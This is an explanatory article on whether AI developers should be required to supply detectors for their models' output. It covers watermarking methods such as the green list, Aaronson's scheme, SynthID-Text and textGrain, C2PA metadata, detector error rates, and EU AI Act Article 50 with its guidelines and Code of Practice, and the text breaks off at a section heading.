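# Should AI developers be required to offer detectors for content their models generate?

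## What a duty to supply a detector means

A detector is a tool that reports whether a text, image, recording or video carries signs of having come from a particular AI system. The companies that build these systems can make their output recognisable in ways that outsiders cannot. The policy question is whether the law should require them to do so and to give other people a way to check. In 2023 this was still a proposal by researchers. On 2 August 2026, requirements took effect under both the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act. Both laws call for detectors that the public can use, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an audit conducted with the human-rights group WITNESS.

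The literary magazine Granta needed such a tool in May 2026 and did not have one. It publishes the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website but has no say in who wins. That spring, people began to suspect that AI had written at least part of one winning story, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a public statement that the magazine had shown the story to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether AI had generated it. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though it also pointed to a few passages that did not fit the pattern. Rausing kept the story online and wrote that "perhaps we never will know".

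Claude's answer was a judgement of style, which any reader could have made and got wrong in the same way. Anthropic can plant a hidden pattern in what Claude writes and test a text for it later, or it can keep a record of Claude's output and search it. Nobody else can do either for Claude, and Anthropic can't do them for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In May 2026 Anthropic could probably not have found a hidden pattern even in Claude's own work, because in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* it promises marks from the first day only for models launched on or after 2 August 2026, with older models to follow. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, held its own review and said it was satisfied that Nazir had used no AI, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

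### Marking, labelling and detecting

A law on AI-generated content can impose three separate duties. Marking means putting a machine-readable sign of AI origin in or on the content, where people normally won't notice it. Labeling means adding a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption under a video. Supplying a detector means giving other people a way to find the mark.

In EU law the first of these falls on the provider, the company that develops a generative AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. Article 50(2) of the AI Act says that providers must ensure their outputs carry a machine-readable mark and are "detectable" as content that AI generated or altered. The deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system in a professional capacity, must label deepfakes and some published text. A newspaper that runs an AI-made video is a deployer, and the company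 whose model made the video is the provider.

A business can be both a provider and a deployer. A company that builds Claude into a product under its own brand, for example, may become the provider of that product. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* warns that Anthropic's mark is designed to meet Anthropic's own obligation and does not by itself meet a deployer's.

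The two duties also cover different content. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark appears in text the model only proofread, which the Act does not require anyone to mark. Stan adds that a publisher can release an article written entirely by AI without a label, because the Act exempts text under human editorial control. The absence of a label is therefore poor evidence about who or what wrote a text.

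A mark is useless to an editor who has no detector to read it, and this is a bigger problem for some marks than for others. Some follow an open standard, so anyone can write software to read them. Others can be read only with a secret number that the provider holds. If a provider used only the second kind and kept the detector to itself, the public could not read the marks even if all of the provider's content carried them.

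The AI Act requires AI-generated content to be "detectable" but does not specify by whom or with what. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits signatories to "make available a detection solution". It must be free, except that smaller companies may charge very heavy users, and it must serve people who come across the content as well as regulators, journalists and researchers. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the relevant section. Other providers in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable in some way, but had not promised to build a tool.

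### Four ways of recognising output

In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) sorts the available techniques into four groups. One is watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. As a language model writes, a secret number called the key biases its choice among words that would serve about equally well. A program that has the key then checks whether the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain.

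Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to a file, usually in the C2PA format (Content Credentials). It can include which tool made the file and when. Anyone with suitable software can read the record, but taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it.

A provider can also log its model's output and check submitted items against the log. This requires the company to store what its customers generate, and the Code mentions the privacy drawbacks. Under the Code, logging is optional and not sufficient on its own.

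A classifier estimates from style whether content is AI-generated, without needing a mark or the provider's help. The Code calls its version "forensic detection" and makes it optional because the drafters did not consider such methods mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

Granta in effect used Claude as a classifier. The other techniques all depend on something the provider does when it generates the content, which is the main reason for placing a legal duty on providers instead of leaving detection to independent firms. This dependence also limits what the duty can achieve because, as Srinivasan points out, a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. Somebody with a suspicious text may have to try one company's tool after another and still not know whether any of them was the right one.

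### The two error rates

A detector's detection rate is the share of marked or AI-made items that it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of items not made by AI that it wrongly flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, because a developer can usually raise the detection rate by accepting weaker evidence, which also produces more false positives.

OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark supply realistic values. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, with the false positive rate set to a target of 1%. (A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, and 200 of them come to roughly 150 words.)

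Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of this kind. ChatGPT wrote 100 of them with the watermark, and students wrote the other 900 unaided. The detector flags 80 of the ChatGPT passages and 9 of the student passages, so about one in ten of the 89 flagged passages is the work of a student who did nothing wrong.

The proportion gets much worse where AI use is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages came from ChatGPT, the same detector would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990, so that more than half of its flags would be false. In general, if *p* is the share of marked items in the pile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

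*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This comes to about 90% in the first case and 45% in the second, with the same detector. Srinivasan judged that even a 1% false positive rate was unlikely to be good enough for many practical purposes, including education, and the arithmetic supports this for any school where most pupils do their own work.

Even a correct flag can be misread. According to Anthropic, a mark indicates that Claude may have processed the content, and people often use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing. A teacher who takes a correctly detected mark as proof of cheating could therefore accuse a student who did the work.

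### What a negative result means

In the first version of the example, the detector passed 911 passages, including 20 written by ChatGPT. Now suppose that another company's model wrote 100 of the 900 passages we assumed were unaided. OpenAI's detector looks for OpenAI's pattern, which those passages do not contain, so it would pass 99 of them and flag one by accident. OpenAI could not catch those 99 by improving its detector. The detector would still pass 911 passages in total, but AI would have written 119 of them, or 13%.

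The companies list further reasons why a detector can miss content their models generated. Claude may have written the text before its model supported marking. The passage may be very short, or someone may have edited it heavily, translated it or mixed it with other writing. For images and sound, OpenAI adds that compression, cropping and noise can degrade a watermark and that platforms sometimes strip metadata when users upload a file. Its help page says that content with no detected signal could still have come from OpenAI.

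A negative result means only that the detector found no marks from the company that supplies it. It cannot show that a human made the content, because the tool cannot distinguish human writing from unmarked machine writing.

Positive evidence of human work has to come from elsewhere. Camera makers have begun to adopt the same C2PA format to certify where a photograph came from, and writers can show their drafts. When Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, The Atlantic reported that Pangram, a commercial classifier, had flagged almost his entire story as AI-generated. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), investigators then spent a month interviewing the people involved and reviewing drafts and document timestamps, and established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours. The Caine Prize confirmed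 the award on 11 November 2026. A clean result from every AI company's watermark detector would have helped Kundizeza somewhat, but could not have replaced the drafts.

### Three positions

Views on what the law should demand fall into roughly three camps. Supporters of a general duty want providers to supply a working detector for every kind of content their models generate, open to anyone who may come across it. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, leans this way. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes him as "gratified" that the EU law passed and "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools. Opponents want no such duty, partly because they worry about stigma, a concern reflected in the title of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). A third group would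 narrow the duty, for example by requiring public detectors for images, audio and video but opening text detectors only to approved users such as regulators, researchers and newsrooms. The Code already allows providers to restrict text detectors this way, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do so. The camps disagree partly about facts: whether a text watermark survives ordinary editing, how often detectors lead to accusations against people who did their own writing, and whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, let the most determined users evade detection. They also disagree about who should have access to detectors and whether the results change what people do.

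## How a developer can make its output detectable

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives the example of a model describing cold weather, where the next word could plausibly be "gray" (50% probability), "overcast" (30%), "gloomy" (15%) or "cloudy" (5%).

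The random numbers behind these draws normally come from a generator whose output nobody keeps. To watermark the text, the provider instead computes them from a secret key and the last few tokens. These numbers look just as random to anyone without the key, but anyone with it can recompute them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for the players, but someone with a record of the moves could work out that they came from pi.

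A person checking a text rarely knows what prompt produced it, so they can't reconstruct the probabilities the model used. Raschka points out that if a provider merely fed the key into an ordinary random draw, it would have to rerun the model on the original prompt to check anything. Practical schemes instead give each candidate token a number that depends only on the key and the few tokens before it, and then favour tokens with high numbers, so the detector needs only the text and the key. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Scott Aaronson, who designed the earliest of these schemes, describes detection without the prompt as the main technical problem he had to solve.

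The sampling software adds the watermark after the model has computed its probabilities, so a provider can start watermarking without retraining the model. For the same reason, anyone who runs a downloaded model can decide whether to include the watermark.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the scheme that is easiest to check by hand. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and samples the token as usual.

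Suppose "overcast" and "cloudy" are green this time, and the bonus doubles their weight relative to the other two words. The probability of "overcast" rises from 30% to 44%, and the probability of "gray" falls from 50% to 37%. The lists change with the preceding text, so the bonus doesn't favor "overcast" across the whole document. But the finished text will contain more green tokens than chance would explain.

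Someone writing without the key has no idea which tokens are green and will hit them at about the rate at which they occur in the vocabulary. If γ is that rate, *T* the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, the test is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how far the count typically varies from the expected count by chance.

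At γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A passage with 120 green tokens therefore has a *z* of about 2.8, which roughly one unmarked passage in 400 would reach. An 800-token passage with the same 60% share has 480 green tokens, 80 more than expected. The standard deviation is only 14.1, so *z* rises to about 5.7, which about one unmarked passage in 100 million would reach. A university that set its threshold at 2.8 and checked 900 essays by honest students should expect to accuse about two of them. With a threshold of 5.7, it would almost certainly accuse none.

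Longer text gives stronger evidence because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Four times as much text therefore doubles *z*. A 20-token sentence with 12 green tokens has the same 60% share, but about a quarter of unmarked sentences of that length would have at least as many. No adjustment of the threshold will make this test reliable on a short social media post.

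OpenAI's scheme works differently but depends on length in much the same way. Rijo reports that it detects about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400, with the same false positive target. Based on the rate at 200 tokens, the square-root rule would predict about 98% at 400. The actual rate may be lower because some passages carry less signal than others and remain hard to detect even at twice the length.

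The weakness of the green list is that the bonus changes the model's probabilities. A large bonus makes the mark easy to find but pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have avoided. Gu, Wang and colleagues note in *Invisible Entropy* that the problem is worst in predictable text, where it is hard to favour a green token without disrupting the sentence.

### Aaronson's scheme

Aaronson had already found a way around this in autumn 2022, while working at OpenAI. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the scheme, but OpenAI's leadership decided not to deploy it and Aaronson never wrote the paper. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, give the exact rule. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number *R* between 0 and 1 for every candidate. If *p* is the candidate's probability, the software picks the one with the largest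 *R*^(1/*p*). With some made-up values of *R*, the weather example looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability *p* | Keyed number *R* | *R*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0008 |

The model writes "overcast". "Cloudy" also had a high keyed number, but its low probability counted heavily against it.

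Across many contexts, each word still appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify, so researchers call the scheme distortion-free. Sander and colleagues explain this as a race between candidate tokens. Each candidate runs a lane of length −ln *R* at speed *p*, and the first to finish becomes the next token. When *R* is uniformly random, the lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, and a candidate's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. The speeds add up to 1, so "gray", with a speed of 0.5, wins 50% of races, and "overcast", with a speed of 0.3, wins 30%.

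To test a text, the detector recomputes *R* for each token and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − *R*). Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average. The "overcast" in the table scores 1.61, whereas "gray" would have scored 0.51. Winning tokens tend to have a high *R*, so a marked text's total is higher than expected for unmarked text, and the detector can calculate exactly how unlikely that total would be if the text were unmarked.

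In this scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so a user who asks for a second version of an answer may get the first one again. Much of the work since 2022 has gone into restoring variety without losing the signal.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking method. The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament between them, using the key to determine the winner.

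A two-round tournament needs four candidates, and the same word may come up more than once. Say the draw produces "gray", "overcast", "gray" and "gloomy". For each round, the key and the preceding tokens assign every word a 0 or a 1:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| gray | 0 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| gloomy | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, "overcast" beats "gray" by 1 to 0. The other "gray" ties with "gloomy" at 0 to 0 and advances on a coin toss. In the final, "overcast" again beats "gray" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "overcast".

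The detector later looks up the same digits and averages them. "Overcast" contributes two 1s, an average of 1, while "gray" would have contributed 0. An author who doesn't know the key uses words with about as many 0s as 1s, so unmarked text averages close to 0.5 and marked text averages higher. The key is equally likely to give any word a 1, so no word is favored over the long run. The model draws new candidates at random each time, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

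Raschka says a real system may use 30 rounds or more. Thirty rounds would require over a billion candidates, so the software calculates how each round would change the probabilities instead of drawing the candidates.

Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving a watermarked model to a portion of its Gemini traffic and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no statistically significant difference between the watermarked and unwatermarked models. According to Anthropic, people in a separate controlled study who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

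A test of this size would very likely have detected a general decline. It is less informative about damage confined to one unusual kind of task, because a thumbs-up records only overall satisfaction and only some users give one. There is also a theoretical reason to expect little harm. Aaronson argues that a language model almost always picks its answer at random from an enormous number of about equally good ones, which leaves plenty of room to steer the choice without a reader noticing. That argument applies to the distortion-free schemes but not to a green list with a large bonus.

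### Why facts, mathematics and code carry little signal

A watermark can only be added where the model has more than one possible next word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so every candidate in the tournament is the same word. It wins whatever digits the key assigns, so the result provides no evidence of the key.

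A single round between two candidates shows the size of the loss. When the candidates are different words, the winner carries a 1 three times out of four, because it carries a 0 only if both candidates do. When they are the same word, the winner carries a 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. If the model gives two words a 50% probability each, the candidates differ in half the rounds and the winner's average is 0.625. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, they differ in only about 2% of rounds and the average is 0.505. The surplus over 0.5 is then about 25 times smaller, so by the square-root rule a detector would need more than 600 times as much text to reach the same confidence.

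This unpredictability is called entropy. It is zero when only one token is possible and rises as more tokens become about equally likely. In *TTMark*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe entropy as a fundamental constraint on distortion-free schemes that treat each token separately. Their method marks adjacent tokens as a pair and detects more in predictable text, but it still requires some choice between possible tokens.

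Rijo reports that OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics than for psychology, though the text of OpenAI's announcement gave no percentages. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a mark than most writing, because a different token would often break the program, but expects the comments in it to carry more. Aaronson, replying to a reader, was more optimistic about code because programmers choose variable names and spacing freely and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. Both could be right, since a long original program offers thousands of choices while a standard loop offers almost none.

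Repetition reduces the signal further. The keyed numbers depend on the last few tokens, so the same numbers come up again when those tokens recur, as they often do in code. Sander and colleagues count each combination of context and token only once when testing a text, since a repeated phrase would otherwise count as fresh evidence. The number of tokens that count in the test may therefore be well below the program's full length.

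A watermark detector will tend to miss light editing and catch translation. If Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, the watermark can attach only to the few words it changed, and Anthropic says these may be too few to detect. If Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the watermark even though a person supplied all the ideas. Someone who writes in Portuguese and publishes Claude's English translation is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who has Claude correct their English.

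### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. In October, OpenAI released its own watermarking method, textGrain, with a technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*.

The report's first author, Xiang Li, explained the idea to China Science Daily in an interview by 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words are still equally likely. With any one key, the choice is more predictable, but the model can still write either word.

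The drop in entropy measures how much randomness the key has removed. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70–30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example has removed 12% of the randomness. Aaronson's original scheme would have removed all of it. OpenAI sets a limit on this percentage in advance, and the software stays within it at every token.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe a method in which software uses a key to sort the vocabulary into a small number of blocks and fill a table with random numbers, one row per block. The software then works out how to shift probability towards the cells with high numbers as far as the budget allows, while keeping each block's overall probability the same. It picks one column of the table, draws a block using that column's shifted probabilities, and draws a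 token from that block. The detector rebuilds the table, looks up the number for each token and adds up scores much as Aaronson's detector does.

A watermark is harder to detect when it leaves more randomness in the model's choice of tokens. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the scheme removes from the choice of that token. A provider that wants its chatbot to give varied answers therefore has to accept a lower detection rate or require longer texts for detection.

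Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee identify a further weakness specific to textGrain. They consider increasingly long texts in which the mark gets sparser and the words get more predictable. In a text of *n* tokens, a share of about *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark, and the chance that a token is anything other than the most likely one falls like *n*^(−*q*). (Here *p* is an exponent, unrelated to the probabilities above.) Detection is possible for Aaronson's scheme when 2*p* + *q* is below 1, and for textGrain in its standard form only when 2*p* + 2*q* is below 1. The conditions are identical if *q* is zero, meaning that the text stays equally unpredictable as it gets longer, but textGrain's becomes stricter as *q* rises. With the mark fully intact (*p* = 0) and *q* = 2/3, detection is possible for Aaronson's scheme but not for textGrain. They trace this to the fixed number of columns in the table,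 and show that another scheme with the same entropy budget would have succeeded. Their result concerns the limit of very long texts, so it doesn't show how well textGrain works on a 300-word essay.

Sander and colleagues at Meta compared several watermarking schemes on 200-token answers from a small open-weight model, adjusting each scheme so that the answers were equally varied. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-Text and textGrain both caught 89% of the watermarked answers and Meta's TextSeal2 caught 91%, a difference within the margin of error.

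Detection rates diverged when Meta turned on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a chatbot. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one accepts or replaces them. The replacements tend to lose the watermark or end up under a different key. SynthID-Text fell to 50% and textGrain to 67%, while TextSeal2, which Meta designed for this situation, stayed at 89%. With OpenAI's own method of speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84% but generated text about 5% less efficiently. Meta was testing its own product against competitors, and the results come from one small model, so they don't give the detection rates for Claude or ChatGPT. They do show that detection can depend heavily on engineering that outsiders never see.

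On 2 December 2026, the French developer Mistral published another scheme in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The scheme builds on Aaronson's rule with several secret keys, and Mistral reported detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

None of these systems needs much extra computation. Anthropic describes the effect on Claude's speed as negligible, and Sander and colleagues put textGrain's added time at 1–3 milliseconds per token in their version and well under half a millisecond in a stripped-down one. The added computation is therefore a weak argument against requiring a text watermark. But if a law requires one without setting a minimum detection rate, a provider can weaken the signal to gain variety or speed and still truthfully say that its text is watermarked.

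### Images and audio

A picture has much more room for a hidden signal than text does. Providers can change a pixel's brightness slightly without anyone noticing, but they can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, give this as the reason text needed its own methods.

In a simple image watermark, the key randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel of, say, a black-and-white picture with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness. The provider makes every +1 pixel one level brighter and every −1 pixel one level darker, which nobody can see. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel's +1 or −1, and adds everything up. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative values mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the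 total is usually within about 50,000 of zero. The watermark adds 1,000,000, so *z* is about 20, compared with 5.7 for the 800-token text.

Real systems must also detect the pattern after someone has resized, cropped or compressed the picture. Google DeepMind's SynthID for images uses trained neural networks to add the signal and to read it. Audio watermarks likewise consist of changes too small to hear. OpenAI licensed SynthID instead of relying on a system of its own. It began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

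### C2PA signatures

OpenAI also attaches provenance metadata, a statement of the content's origin, in the C2PA format. The software that writes the statement computes a fingerprint of the content, a short code that changes if the content does, and adds it to the statement. It then signs the statement with a key that only the provider holds.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which providers can publish without helping anyone sign a false statement. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint still matches the content, the statement came from that provider and the file hasn't changed since. A text watermark usually uses one secret key for both marking and checking, although Meta's scheme lets a provider publish part of the key for a weaker public test.

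A valid signature is also far stronger evidence than a high *z*. Its strength doesn't depend on the length of the content, and an ordinary photograph won't acquire one by chance. Claude, which produces image files by writing code, attaches C2PA credentials to formats such as PNG, JPEG and SVG. Meta also uses the standard, according to InfoQ (2026).

The statement is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the content. A screenshot, for example, is a new file with no record of where the picture on the screen came from. Even resizing a picture can break the metadata, according to OpenAI. Most people who remove metadata in these ways aren't trying to hide anything.

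OpenAI uses both metadata and a watermark on images because metadata is easy to lose. The metadata can carry details such as the editing history, while the watermark carries much less information but is more likely to survive a screenshot. With text, 樊 points out, a document's metadata survives even if someone rewrites every sentence, but can vanish when they copy or convert the file. A statistical watermark stays with the words when someone pastes them into an email, but weakens as they reword them. People mostly take text out of a chatbot by copying and pasting, so detecting it depends almost entirely on the watermark.

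### Searching the provider's own records

Checking a text against a log of the model's output would avoid the statistical problems of short passages, provided the passage is distinctive. If the text is predictable, a match doesn't show that the model wrote it. For example, a student and a chatbot may independently write the same standard three-line loop taught in programming courses.

The main objection to keeping a searchable archive of outputs is privacy. People give chatbots their medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work, and the answers often repeat the details. The archive would attract hackers and court orders, and the company would have to keep it for as long as it wanted the detector to work. With a watermark, the company has to store only the key. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation.

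In the comments on Aaronson's post, Tim McCormack proposed a version in which the provider would cut each answer into chunks and store only a fingerprint of each chunk, not the text itself. Someone with a suspicious text could process it the same way and ask whether any of its fingerprints were in the database. Editing one paragraph would leave the chunks elsewhere intact, so they would still match.

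Storing only fingerprints of text chunks protects the archive much better than storing the text, though not completely. Someone who can guess the exact wording of a chunk can find out whether the model wrote it. This could reveal a patient's diagnosis if the model wrote a form letter in which only the name and diagnosis vary. Longer chunks are harder to guess but more likely to contain an edit, and changing a single word changes the fingerprint. To recognise reworded passages, the provider would have to keep the text or some summary of its meaning, which would remove much of the privacy benefit.

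Another reader, Danylo Yakymenko, asked what would stop Anthropic from taking any text and adding its fingerprint to the database. Nothing in McCormack's design would prevent this. A university that disciplined a student over a match would be relying on Anthropic's word that the entry was genuine, unless an independent auditor could check the log.

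## What European Union law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark, and make detectable, the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems generate. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires their technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", within the limits of what is "technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

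A company outside the EU has the same duties if it puts its system on the EU market, and it may also have them if people in the EU use the output.

### The four qualities

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define four adjectives that Article 50 uses but leaves undefined. A solution is effective if it detects the provider's own marks and lets people tell the provider's output from other content. It is reliable if it does so accurately on unaltered content of every kind the system produces. It is robust if it still does so after ordinary alterations or a deliberate attack. It is interoperable if it works alongside other companies' tools, whatever marks they use.

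The Commission attached no numbers to these definitions, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI's detection rates for short passages count as reliable. A regulator would presumably have to compare those rates with other providers' rates.

The Commission interprets "technically feasible" as an objective test. If a suitable technique is available on the market, a start-up that lacks the engineers to implement it can't claim it is infeasible, although the start-up can argue separately that the cost is disproportionate to the benefit. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which excludes research still at the experimental stage. A newly published watermarking scheme therefore doesn't immediately raise the standard, but providers must keep updating their methods as practice improves.

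### What providers can leave unmarked

The main exception is for systems that assist with standard editing. A related one covers systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, and a third covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Commission's examples of exempt text include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI-generated translations. Providers must mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of the original. Removing red-eye from a photograph is exempt, but inserting a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning is not.

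The Commission's final text treats translation as exempt, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's table of the rules published in August, lists it as not exempt. One of the table's columns is still headed "Draft Guidelines", so the entry may be left over from the version the Commission put out for consultation in May. The exemption matters to the Portuguese writer in the previous section, whose translated essay would carry a full-strength watermark. The Act neither requires nor forbids that watermark.

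The Commission also places source code outside Article 50(2), including comments that form an integral part of it. A computer science department therefore can't count on the Act when it checks programming assignments for AI-generated code. The Commission also leaves out single words, image captions, messages that pass only between machines, and some strictly technical documents that stay within the companies involved.

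### What deployers must label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In an evidently artistic or satirical work, deployers need only disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit this label if a person has reviewed the text for more than spelling and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

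Even a short story written entirely by AI would probably need no label under these rules, because text cannot be a deepfake and fiction isn't normally published to inform the public. Magazines like Granta would still have to rely on the provider's mark.

The labelling duty also does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission gives the examples of students who use AI to write their homework and individuals who share deepfakes on social media. If a student hands in a ChatGPT essay, the AI Act requires OpenAI to mark the text but does not require the student to label it, though the student may be breaking the university's rules. Social media platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duties under Article 50 either, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks. In both situations, Article 50 provides the person who receives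 the content with only the provider's mark and a tool to read it.

### Where the duty to supply a detector comes from

Article 50 does not use the word "detector", but the Commission's guidelines state that marking without available means of detection "will not suffice to comply". They also state that the provider must make those means available to people who may be exposed to the content. In the Commission's view, then, an image is not "detectable" if only the company that made it, or a regulator on request, can detect it.

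Good arguments support the Commission's interpretation. Article 50(2) lists "marked" and "detectable" separately, so "detectable" should mean something more than "marked". The rule is meant to let people distinguish AI-generated content from other content, and a secret detector would not help them do that. Article 50(5) also requires that the information referred to in the preceding paragraphs reach the people concerned in a clear form.

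But Article 50(5) also requires the information to reach them no later than their first exposure to the content. For a deepfake label, this means the start of the video. For a detector, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the tool. This is a very loose reading, since a person who never thinks to check never receives the information. An IP STARS commentary that cites the May draft suggests another way to reconcile the two provisions. Article 50(5) would guarantee that people can perceive that content is AI-generated when it matters, and they could then use the means provided under Article 50(2) to find out more. On this view, a detector would still be necessary but not enough.

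The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the law firm William Fry expects them to shape what supervisors demand from the outset. Another firm, McCann FitzGerald, advises clients in *AI Transparency* that detection tools must be available to people likely to encounter the content. A provider that marked its output but kept the detector to itself would be relying on the Court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

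The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. By 5 November, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), listed them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

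The Code of Practice goes into much more detail. Bontcheva and colleagues, six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office, led the drafting from September 2025, with three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants. They published the final text on 10 June 2026. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is true in that nobody has to sign it and a provider that doesn't sign may comply by other adequate means. But signatories promise a good deal that isn't in Article 50, such as a free detector.

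| | AI Act | Commission's guidelines | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Non-binding interpretation | Voluntary |
| Marks | Machine-readable | Any technique or combination with the four qualities | Signed metadata and a watermark, or a watermark alone for plain text |
| Detector | Outputs must be "detectable" | Available to people who may be exposed to the content | One for every type of mark the provider uses |
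| Price | No rule | No rule | Free, with an exception for smaller providers |
| Checking across companies | Solutions must be "interoperable" | Industry standards where they exist, compatible tools until then | A shared arrangement by 2 February 2027 |

The duty to supply some means of detection comes from the Commission's interpretation of the statute, and only the Code requires that it be free of charge.

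### Marks under the Code

Signatories promise to mark images, audio, video and what the Code calls containerised text, such as a PDF or Word file, with both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. A provider may use a different technique, or just one, if it can prove to regulators that the result is at least as good.

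Very short text needs no watermark, and Orrick gives the limit as 200 tokens. The drafters knew the signal would be weak in slightly longer texts, but they still required a watermark in them.

The Code calls for "low error rates" but doesn't specify a maximum. Signatories must test their tools before launch and regularly afterwards, on content of different lengths and subjects. The tests must also cover a list of ordinary changes, including compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing followed by scanning. Until independent benchmarks exist, signatories may use their own. They may involve outside experts but don't have to. A company with a weak watermark could therefore test it honestly and still argue that it had done what was feasible.

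### The detector signatories must supply

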